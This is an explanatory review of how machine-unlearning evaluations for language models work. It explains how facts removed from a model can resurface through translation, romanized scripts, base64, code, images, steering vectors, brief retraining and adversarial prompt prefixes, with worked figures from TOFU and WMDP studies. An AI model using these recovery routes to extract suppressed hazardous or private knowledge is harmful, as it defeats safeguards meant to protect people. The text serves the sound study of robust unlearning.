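# Recovering Unlearned Knowledge Through Other Languages, Encodings and Images

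## What unlearning is and why one fact can be asked for in many forms

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn to continue text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over a vast body of writing. They memorise some of that writing, including personal details. A developer who later wants to remove part of it cannot look it up and delete it, because the weights are not labelled by the data they came from.

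Privacy law was the first reason to try unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and language models can repeat things like social security numbers from their training text, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Copyright is another reason. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, targeted J.K. Rowling's novels while several AI companies faced lawsuits over training data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worried about knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such information, but this leaves the knowledge in the model, where a cleverly built prompt may still reach it.

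The clean solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the offending data, but this usually takes too much computing time. Pretraining Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning run took about one. Retraining also requires the complete original training set (Fan, Liu and colleagues, *Simplicity Prevails*, 2024), which few people outside the developer have.

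Unlearning methods therefore use two sets of examples. The forget set holds the material the model should lose, and the retain set holds the material it should keep. The unlearned model is compared with a reference model, trained without the forget set, which shows how a model never trained on the facts would answer. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls this the retain model, and *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) calls it the retain-only oracle. Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is better called the original model.

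A reference model scores above zero because some of its guesses are right. Skow and colleagues account for this by measuring residual access, the share of the original model's advantage over the reference model that remains after unlearning.

### How the methods work

Nearly all methods continue training with a new objective. Fan and colleagues write it as the sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training pushes down:

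$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a question, y is its answer, and λ is the importance of keeping everything else intact. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

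Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary loss, so that each step makes the right answer less probable. Adding the retain loss turns it into gradient difference. But log p has no lower bound, so gradient ascent can keep reducing it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues show, in a simple classifier, that the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has lost the answer as before. In their language-model experiments, gradient ascent soon made the model produce gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

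Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the forget loss with

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades. This loss cannot fall below zero. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model, the example stops pulling on the weights. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

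Fan and colleagues argue that distance from the original model is a poor guide to how much forgetting an example needs. A weakly memorised answer needs little, yet NPO keeps lowering its probability while doing too little to unlearn strongly memorised answers. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model's probability, p₀, and uses only the answer's probability under the model being trained, adjusted for the answer's length.

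Direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for fitting chatbots to human preferences, uses pairs of replies and makes one more likely relative to the other. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for unlearning, with "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and instead trained models directly on a hundred versions of "I don't know".

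Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, puts its loss on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For every token t (a word or piece of a word) in the forget text, training moves the hidden state h(t) at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by a factor c. For retain text it holds the state near its original value h₀(t):

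$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

The setting α balances the two parts. Later layers then cannot easily use the scrambled states. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, which limits the compute it needs on large models.

### TOFU and WMDP

Researchers compare these methods on a handful of test beds, and two of them recur throughout the work on other languages and formats.

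TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the biographies from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set) and set the task of making the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the models could only have learned the facts from fine-tuning. This also makes a reference model practical to build, by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors.

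The TOFU score for forgetting compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model favour right answers over wrong ones on the forget set. The score, called forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test, and a high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. A separate score, model utility, combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. When Fan and colleagues trained a Llama-2 chat model to forget 5% of the authors, forget quality was 0.99 with SimNPO, 0.79 with NPO, and below 10⁻⁸ with gradient ascent, gradient difference and "I don't know" training. Model utility fell from 0.62 to zero with gradient ascent, but only to 0.58 with SimNPO. TOFU is an English dataset, so these scores cover only answers to English questions.

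WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so that the benchmark would not reveal the dangerous knowledge. Models learn this material in pretraining, so training a true reference model without it would be too expensive, and the usual target is 25% accuracy, the score expected from random guessing. With RMU, Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. They did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but there were large losses in virology and computer security, the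 subjects closest to the target.

### One fact on six surfaces

Suppose TOFU included a novelist named Mira Toland, born in Tartu. The forget set would contain a question about her birthplace and its answer, both in English, but a user could ask for the birthplace in other forms. A surface is any language, script, encoding, format or input type in which someone can ask for the same fact.

| Surface | What the user sends | What the model has to manage |
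|---|---|---|
| English | Where was Mira Toland born? | Read English |
| Hindi | मीरा टोलैंड का जन्म कहाँ हुआ था? | Read Hindi and match the respelled name |
| Romanized Hindi | Mira Toland ka janm kahan hua tha? | Read Hindi in Latin letters |
| Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters | V2hlcmUgd2FzIE1pcmEgVG9sYW5kIGJvcm4/ | Decode the string, then read English |
| Code | `author = {"name": "Mira Toland", "birthplace": "` | Complete the record |
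| Image | Her portrait, with the text "Where was this person born?" | Match the face to a name |

An English-only forget set covers only the first row. Every forget loss described above is an average over the examples in the forget set, with no term for the fact itself. Lowering the probability of "Tartu" after one English sentence may or may not lower it after the Hindi one, which shares no letters with it. That depends on how the network stores the fact. If both sentences lead to the same internal representation of Toland and her birthplace (researchers call this a shared concept space), a change there would affect both. A change confined to the path from English words would leave the path from Hindi words intact.

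The two Hindi rows spell out the same sentence in different scripts, but unlearning a fact with questions in one script can leave it almost intact when the question is asked in the other. Skow and colleagues unlearned TOFU facts with romanized Hindi questions, keeping the answers in native script, and then asked which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanized question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in native script. This is one question, picked as an illustration, but they also report that unlearning in either script generally carries over only weakly to the other.

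Wrong answers in the lower rows of the table are weak evidence of forgetting. A model that cannot decode base64, for example, will fail the fourth question whether or not it still holds the fact.

### Suppression and removal

If a model fails to answer a question in English but answers the same question in Hindi, the fact is still in its weights, and unlearning has only suppressed it by blocking one way of getting it out. Removal would take the fact out of the weights, so that no rewording, translation or tampering with the model's internals could bring it back.

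If a model leaks a fact on any surface more often than the reference model guesses it, removal failed. Finding no leak is much weaker evidence that removal succeeded. Xiang and colleagues unlearned TOFU facts and then added a single correcting direction to the model's hidden states while it was running, without further training or supplying any of the forgotten facts. This restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma2-9B, two open multilingual models. One direction, the same for every question, can hardly contain the biographies of the forgotten authors, so the details must still have been in the weights.

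RMU looked more robust at first. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read WMDP answers off the hidden states, and the classifiers did barely better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts jailbroke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they tried this on just two prompts. They still concede that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later the same year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, retrained unlearned models on two examples from the forget set, repeated up to 20 times. For gradient ascent and RMU, this closed about three quarters of the gap to the original model on average. Two passages do not teach a model the answers to hundreds of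 questions about biology and hacking, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning.

### "Who's Harry Potter?" in Spanish and Russian

The question of other languages arose early, with the model that made unlearning widely known. In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, published a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They first built a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the novels with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the altered text through the model to see what it would predict without the original terms, and combined these predictions with a comparison against a copy trained further on the books. They then fine-tuned the model to make the resulting generic predictions on the original text. Given "Harry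 Potter's two best friends are", the fine-tuned model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on common benchmarks barely changed.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran harder tests on this model. For one, they had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian. None of the 17 earlier works in their survey had tried another language. They scored the replies with Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity measure, in which GPT-4 grades each reply for unmistakable Harry Potter content. In English, the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original. Both models scored much lower in Spanish and Russian than in English, and the unlearned one stayed below the original. Lynch and colleagues concluded that the unlearning had generalised across languages to a meaningful degree, but cautioned that Llama-2's poor performance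 in Spanish and Russian limited what they could measure.

A follow-up by an overlapping team eases that worry for Spanish. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a Familiarity of 0.683 for the original model in Spanish, higher than its 0.533 in English, so there was plenty of knowledge to remove. After training with the "Who's Harry Potter?" method, the scores fell to 0.040 in Spanish and 0.044 in English. The two papers differ on how well the original model does in Spanish, so their absolute scores are hard to compare, but in both the unlearned model scores lower in Spanish than the original.

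The Familiarity score may be part of the reason the earliest cross-language test found no leak. It rewards characteristic names and terms, which the method trains the model to avoid, and names such as Hermione and Hogwarts keep their spelling in Spanish. This would not explain the Russian result, because Russian writes the names in Cyrillic. When Lynch and colleagues switched to trivia questions, most of the apparent forgetting disappeared. The unlearned model scored close to the original on two-choice questions and higher on short-answer ones. Classifiers reading the hidden states recovered the answers to the easier questions equally well from both models. The Spanish and Russian tests measured only Familiarity, so they don't show whether trivia questions in either language would have drawn out the facts.

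## Building baselines that separate forgetting from inability

A model can fail a Hindi question because unlearning worked, because it could never recall the fact when asked in Hindi, because it reads Hindi badly, or because the translation is wrong. The failed answer looks the same in every case. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to ask the original, reference and unlearned models the same questions and score each model separately for every language, encoding and image format.

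### What each of the three scores is for

The original model's score shows whether there was anything to forget on that surface, and the reference model's score shows how well a model can do by guessing, which can be surprisingly well. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into nine languages and used the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti to illustrate knowledge surviving in French after unlearning in English. Asked in French where he was born, the unlearned model correctly answered Kuwait. A model never trained on facts about him might give the same answer based on his surname.

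TOFU also has less obvious regularities. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned it into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model older than the benchmark, on 100 to 500 of them. Accuracy also rose significantly on held-out questions, even though these were about different invented people. This is why the reference model needs to be fine-tuned on the remaining authors. A base model without that fine-tuning would guess worse, making the unlearned model's good guesses look like leaks.

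The reference model should be fine-tuned in the same languages as the original model. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) teach the original model invented profiles in four languages and test it in four more, but they train the reference model in all eight. The reference model therefore gets practice in the four additional languages that the original didn't get, which could raise its score in those languages.

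The reference score also shows how high a model can score on a metric without knowing the forgotten facts. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about recent events in ten languages. On the forgotten facts, their reference model matched the expected answer exactly only 7% of the time, against 70% for the original model. But the average embedding similarity between its answers and the expected ones, a measure of closeness in meaning, was 0.57, against 0.87 for the original. A wrong death toll for a hurricane is still similar in text to the right one, so without the reference score for comparison, 0.57 would look like a serious leak.

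Retained facts need testing on the same surfaces. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a model unlearned with Arabic examples using NPO still scored 0.596 on retained facts in Arabic (the score measures word overlap with the right answer), but averaged 0.030 in the other nine languages. Such a model will also fail questions about the forget set in those languages, and that failure doesn't show whether it forgot the targeted facts in particular. A general benchmark may miss this damage. After gradient ascent, another of their models scored 78.7% on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, close to the original's 80.9%, but its word-overlap score on retained facts in the unlearning language fell from 0.827 to 0.078.

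### Residual access, with numbers

Skow and colleagues combine the three scores into one number:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

Each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length and averaged over the questions before the division. R is 0 when the unlearned model matches the reference and 1 when unlearning changed nothing.

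Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did not report R, but they published the three scores needed to calculate it for each of their ten languages. The table uses the model they unlearned in Russian with gradient difference plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs.

| Question and answer in | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Unlearned ÷ original | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
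| Russian (used for unlearning) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

For Hindi, R = (0.48 − 0.31) / (0.98 − 0.31) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25. The simple ratio of unlearned to original, which Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues plot in their heatmaps, makes Arabic and Hindi look equally leaky, but R is almost twice as high for Arabic. The difference comes from the reference model, which gives the right Hindi answers a probability of 0.31, perhaps because Hindi text breaks into many small tokens that are easy to predict from the ones before.

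The Russian row has a negative R because the unlearned model assigns the right answers a lower probability than a model that never saw them. This is worse than forgetting because it reveals which facts someone tried to remove, and it often comes with damage beyond those facts. In the unlearning language, Shao and colleagues' gradient-ascent models got 0.7% of the forgotten facts right, a tenth of the reference model's rate, and did no better on the retained facts.

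R is unreliable when the original model could not access the knowledge either. Suppose the original scores 0.12 in Wolof, the reference 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.11. Then R = 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, which would suggest that half the knowledge survived. If the unlearned score shifts by 0.01 either way, R becomes 0 or 1. If the original and the reference score the same, the formula divides by zero. None of these values measures unlearning, because the original model had no accessible knowledge in Wolof to remove.

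Models often score poorly in other languages even before unlearning when researchers teach the facts in only one. After Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU in English, it scored 93 out of 100 on the forget set in English but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered the Chinese score of 14 by 4 points, with a margin of error of 5, so the model may have forgotten nothing or lost more than half its score. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching the facts in all ten languages, and the original model scored at least 0.90 in each. But because the model learned the facts directly in every language, a leak in one doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge transferred from another.

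Skow and colleagues rank a language by residual access only if the original model scores at least 0.10 in it and beats the reference model by at least 0.05. When they translated both question and answer, between 36 and 117 of the 173 other language-script pairs met both thresholds, depending on the model and the language it had learned the facts in. These thresholds are low. At a gap of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the unlearned model's score changes R by 0.2, so a tester with few questions should require a wider gap.

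A general language test is a poor substitute for this filter. On Belebele, which has four choices per question, Llama-3.2-3B scored 25.2% in Somali, 25.7% in Igbo and 22.9% in Portuguese, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet when Skow and colleagues taught this model facts in other languages, Portuguese was among the five languages in which it gained the most access to them. Its Portuguese Belebele score probably reflects some trouble with the test format. The filter must test whether the original model can answer the questions about the forget set, which requires asking it those questions.

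### Stopping every method at the same amount of forgetting

R also depends on when training stops. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues ran every method for five epochs (passes over the data) and found that NPO spread less to other languages than gradient difference and did less harm to retained facts. After unlearning in English, the right answers to French questions had a probability of 0.68 with NPO and 0.24 with gradient difference. But in English, NPO had only lowered the probability on the forget set to 0.25, while gradient difference had lowered it to zero. NPO had covered 82% of the distance from the original model to the reference. Across their ten languages, this figure ranges from 63% in Hindi to 85% in Japanese. At least part of NPO's smaller effect on other languages and retained facts may be due to unfinished unlearning, and the researchers note that gradient difference converges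 faster.

Skow and colleagues prevent this with a matched stopping rule. They measure progress in each source language as 1 − R, the share of the gap between the original and reference models that unlearning has closed. They check the model at short intervals and keep the first checkpoint where progress averages at least 95% across the source languages and is at least 90% in each. The 90% minimum is needed because a high average can hide incomplete unlearning in one language. For example, progress of 100%, 100% and 85% averages 95%, but the model still leaks knowledge in the third language. None of the ten NPO models above would have met both conditions.

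Without the rule, a method that has destroyed the model would appear to have removed the target facts thoroughly in every language, and a method that has barely begun unlearning would appear to preserve retained facts well. Under the rule, the three methods that Skow and colleagues tested in their largest experiment ended with average source-language removal of 97.2% (SimNPO), 99.7% (gradient difference) and 100.2% (RMU). Differences between them in other languages are therefore hard to attribute to one method having trained for longer.

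Hwang and colleagues instead match methods on retained knowledge. They tune each method until the probability of the right answers to retained questions, in the training languages, meets a threshold of 90% of its value before unlearning, and then compare how much each has forgotten. This suits a developer who has a fixed tolerance for damage and wants to know how much forgetting is possible within it. Matching on forgetting is better for studying leaks, because a leak in Hindi means little if the model still answers in English.

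One run per method is not enough either. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that performance varied significantly between checkpoints of a single training run. Skow and colleagues ran their source-language comparisons using five different orderings of the training data.

### When translation only makes the model answer more often

Doshi and Cooper Stickland's paper also shows the risk of omitting these baselines. They tested unlearned models on reworded WMDP questions, including translations into eleven other languages, and reported that accuracy rose by up to 1,750%. Their models included Zephyr-7B with RMU and Llama-3-8B with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's output on ordinary text close to the original model's. Hindi was the most effective rewording of the biology questions for both models.

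Their paper gives the accuracy over all questions and the accuracy over those the model actually answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share it answered. The last row of the table corrects for guessing. Since guessing gets a quarter right, the share of questions the model answers from knowledge is roughly

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25 \times \text{share answered}}{0.75}$$

| WMDP biology | Zephyr, RMU: English | Zephyr, RMU: Hindi | Llama, LLMU: English | Llama, LLMU: Hindi |
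|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 14.6% | 29.3% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| Share answered | 37% | 91% | 5% | 77% |
| Accuracy when answering | 39.1% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 48.6% |
| Answered from knowledge (k) | 7% | 9% | 2% | 24% |

Zephyr's accuracy was twice as high in Hindi as in English, a gain of 14.7 points, entirely because it answered more questions. If its success rate on the questions it answered had stayed at the English level, the gain would have been 21 points, but that rate was lower in Hindi, which reduced the gain by about 6 points. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions it answered from knowledge rose from 7% to 9%, too small a change to count as recovery.

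For Llama, answering more often added about 43 points and lower accuracy subtracted 8, which leaves the reported gain of 34. The two cases look alike in that breakdown but differ after correction for guessing. In Hindi, Llama answered about three quarters of the questions and got nearly half of those right, far above chance. After the correction, it could answer roughly a quarter of the biology test in Hindi, against 2% in English. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.4% in English to 48.6% in Hindi, but this doesn't indicate lost knowledge, since the few it answered in English may well have been the ones it found easiest.

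The English scores are low partly because Doshi and Cooper Stickland tuned most of their models, including the Llama one, until accuracy fell below 20%, which is lower than a model would score by guessing on every question. That target favours models that decline to answer or write nonsense. They took the Zephyr model ready-made from Li and colleagues, who had reported 31.2% for it on the same questions. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's figure of 14.6% is probably lower because they counted missing answers as wrong. The 1,750% rise also comes from one of these low English scores. On the cybersecurity questions, Llama with LLMU went from 1.0% in English to 17.8% in Farsi, which is still below what guessing would give.

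The Hindi scores are also the best of about forty rewordings, including versions that begin with worked examples from other subjects. The highest of forty noisy scores tends to be too high. With nearly 1,300 questions, the excess might be two or three points, which is too small to matter for Llama but is more than half of Zephyr's margin over chance.

We cannot compute residual access (R) even for Llama, because the paper gives no Hindi score for either original model. With 25% as a stand-in for the reference, Zephyr's 29.3% would give R = 0.43 if the original model had scored 35% in Hindi, but R = 0.12 if it had scored 60%. Running the original models once on the Hindi questions would have provided the missing scores.

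A tester can keep refusals out of the score by taking the most probable of the four answer letters, whether or not the model would have written it. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports checks of this kind on the same biology questions. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with another method, ELM, to 57.3%, not far from the original Zephyr's 66.5%. Accuracy was also high when measured from the output probabilities and with classifiers reading the hidden states. This is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than a rise in the accuracy of written answers alone.

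### Can the prompt supply the answer?

A correct answer may also come from the query. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to attacks that search for a string that can be placed before any question to make an unlearned model answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues (2024) had found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%, which they took as a failure of unlearning.

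Feng and colleagues compared the number of bits needed to encode the test answers with the number a short string can hold. Naming one of four choices takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The test has just under 1,300 questions, so getting 55% of them right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The model's vocabulary has some 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode those answers. The actual requirement is lower, since guessing alone would get about a quarter of the questions right.

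The researchers tested whether a string with enough room to hold the test answers could carry them to another model. They trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, searched for a string that worked well on that model, and gave the string to the original model, which lacked this training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the rise may come from the string drawing out what the model already knew. But the result shows that a score can rise this much without any unlearning, so a similar rise in an unlearned model cannot prove that unlearning failed.

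Plain translation is far less exposed to this problem because nobody adjusts the Hindi wording against the model's answers, so an answer key can't build up in it. Even a tester who tries forty rewordings and reports the best one adds only log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information, enough to encode the answers to fewer than three questions. The irrelevant Hindi text contains no biology.

Translation can still leak individual answers, because translators often see them. Skow and colleagues sent each question to the translating model together with its answer, and Shao and colleagues included the underlying fact. The translation can then give hints through its grammar. The English question about which genre Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in doesn't reveal the author's sex, but the Hindi version uses the feminine verb form *likhtī*. This doesn't help with the genre, but it would give away the answer to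 a Hindi question about whether the author is a man or a woman. The reference model catches such cases because it can use the same hints, so a fact that it gets right in Hindi but not in English is worth rechecking.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information an attack could inject and report results in several formats. The format alone can determine the outcome. With a string found by the same kind of search, the model scored 53.9% when the test compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer.

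### Checking the translations

A bad translation can make a test wrongly indicate forgetting or a leak. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" translated as "where". The model may then name a country or a venue, which answers the translated question but not the original one.

The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which a second system translates the question back into English and a person or model compares the result with the original. Hwang and colleagues had people make the comparison. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) used one language model to compare the two English versions and another to revise translations that failed, repeating the process until a human annotator agreed that the versions matched. Shao and colleagues hid the original English from the back-translator so that it could not use it to repair mistakes. A second model then reviewed every item, and people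 audited 20 samples of 100. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues had native speakers read 100 translations per language, and these readers found only minor problems of style.

The 174 language-script pairs were too many to check by hand, so Skow and colleagues used an automatic quality score, back-translation and failure counts, and flagged any language that fell far below the median. They excluded Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian from fine-tuning because each fell far below it on at least two measures. The screen is lenient because it compares languages with each other. The median quality score was 0.768 and the cutoff was 0.301, so a language could score less than half the median and still pass. Back-translation is also least reliable for low-resource languages, where it is most needed, because a poor result may come from an error in translating back.

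Translated questions need a separate rule for names. *Knowledge Beyond Language* leaves names in Latin letters so that the model can tell who the question is about. Skow and colleagues' Hindi example respells the name in Devanagari. Keeping the Latin spelling makes the question easier but tests less, since the English name alone may be enough for the model to find the fact. Machine translation can also mistranslate names. In Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues' French questions, Al-Kuwaiti became "al-Koweïtien", the French adjective for someone from Kuwait.

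The three baseline scores partly protect R from undetected errors. If a tenth of the Hindi questions are so garbled that all three models do equally badly on them, both differences in the formula for R shrink by a tenth and R stays the same. If most are garbled, the original model's score falls so low that the language fails the filter. Errors distort R only when they affect the three models differently, as when the original model still recognises a misspelled name and the unlearned one does not.

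## Scoring answers that arrive in another language

Scoring errors can make a tester miss a leak or report a false one, even with good baselines and accurate translations. Most automatic scores compare the model's answer with a reference answer in the language of the question. After unlearning, some models reply in a different language, a failure known as language confusion. Their correct answers then get low scores, and the knowledge is wrongly counted as forgotten.

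Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced an extreme case in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*. They invented 40 people, gave each seven attributes such as birthplace, job and religion, and wrote a question and answer for each attribute in five languages. They fine-tuned models on all five versions until the answers were nearly perfect, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference on only the English versions to make the models unlearn some of the people.

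When asked in English where Susan Ashley was born, Llama-3.1-8B output "Esta persona nació en México". The reference answer was "This person was born in Mexico", so the model still had the fact, but the two sentences share no words (even "México" differs by an accent). When asked about her job, the model output in Spanish that she was an accountant, but her profile listed her as a pilot. A word-overlap score gives both answers zero, although the first is correct.

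### How much of the answer is in the wrong language

To measure the confusion, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into overlapping fragments (n-grams) of three, four, five and six units and run a language detector on every fragment. Their N-Mix score is the percentage of fragments in a language other than the question's, averaged over the four lengths:

$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6} 100 \times \frac{\text{fragments of length } n \text{ in another language}}{\text{all fragments of length } n}$$

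Llama-3.1-8B scored 99 on English questions, 9 on German ones and below 1 on Spanish, Hindi and Thai. Qwen2-7B did worse, answering almost everything in Chinese after English-only unlearning with gradient difference. The table lists its word-overlap scores beside the share of its answers that a language model judged to contain the right fact in any language.

| Question language | N-Mix | Forget set: word overlap | Forget set: judged correct | Retain set: word overlap | Retain set: judged correct |
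|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| English | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 96 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 100 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

A tester who looked only at word overlap on the forget set would conclude that English-only unlearning had worked perfectly in four languages. If the tester also measured word overlap on the retain set, they would probably conclude that the model had lost everything, when it still knew about 90% of the retained facts.

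The retain-set columns are stronger evidence than the forget-set columns. All the forget-set scores are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the forget set covers only two people, with seven questions each. If so, the judge accepted 6 of 14 answers in English. Guessing at random from the possible values (two genders, three religions, ten countries and so on) would get about 3 of 14 right. Without a reference model, it is hard to tell how much of the forget set survived unlearning.

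The confusion disappeared when the researchers taught Qwen2 the facts in English only, and when they applied unlearning in all five languages. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, hardly showed it. The researchers suggest that gradient ascent penalises only the English words of an answer, so a model with strong links between languages can lower its loss by switching to the Chinese or Spanish equivalents. This fits the results for English questions, but doesn't directly explain why Qwen2 also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, since gradient ascent hadn't penalised the German and Russian answers.

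Milder mixing is probably more typical. When Skow and colleagues applied SimNPO unlearning in three languages at once, a judge flagged language mixing in 7% to 13% of answers. Hwang and colleagues also report mixed-language answers in μ²-Bench.

### What each scoring method catches and misses

Here are four possible replies to the question about Susan Ashley's birthplace. The third is the one Llama-3.1 gave.

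| Reply | Correct? | Word overlap | N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person was born in Mexico. | Yes | 1.00 | near 0 |
| This person was born in Canada. | No | 0.83 | near 0 |
| Esta persona nació en México. | Yes | 0.00 | near 100 |
| Esta persona nació en Canadá. | No | 0.00 | near 100 |

The usual word-overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. The wrong reply about Canada shares five of six words with the reference, so it scores 0.83, and a tester can report a leak that isn't there. In Llama 2, where language confusion was negligible, the English forget set scored 0.87 after unlearning, which looks like almost no forgetting. But only 36% of the answers matched the reference exactly, and the judge accepted 43%. The answers that didn't match exactly must have averaged about 0.80, presumably because they repeated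 the sentence template. On TOFU, which has the same problem, Xiang and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L recall of 0.44 for Qwen2.5-7B before they had taught it any of the facts.

The likelihood of the reference answer, taken as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, can expose a fact behind a refusal. But template words inflate likelihood too. Suppose "This person was born in Mexico." has seven tokens, and the model gives "Mexico" a probability of 0.1 (a blind guess among ten countries) and each of the others 0.99. The score is

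$$(0.99^6 \times 0.1)^{1/7} \approx 0.71$$

which looks like solid knowledge. Subtracting the reference model's score, as residual access does, removes most of this inflation. Likelihood also misses language confusion if the tester scores only the English answer, because the model may have moved its probability to the Spanish one. The remedy is to score the Spanish answer to the English question as well.

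An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Xiang and colleagues use a multilingual one to compare the model's reply x with the reference y:

$$S = \frac{P_E(x,y) + P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\big(1 - P_C(x,y)\big)\big(1 - P_N(x,y)\big)$$

P_E, P_C and P_N are the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither. The score is high only if the two sentences imply each other, so paraphrases pass, while refusals and wrong facts fail. Partial leaks mostly fail too. For example, if the reference is "Toland was born in Tartu, Estonia" and the model replies "Toland was born in Estonia", the reply doesn't imply the reference, so P_N is high. The last factor then pushes the score towards zero, even though the model has revealed the country.

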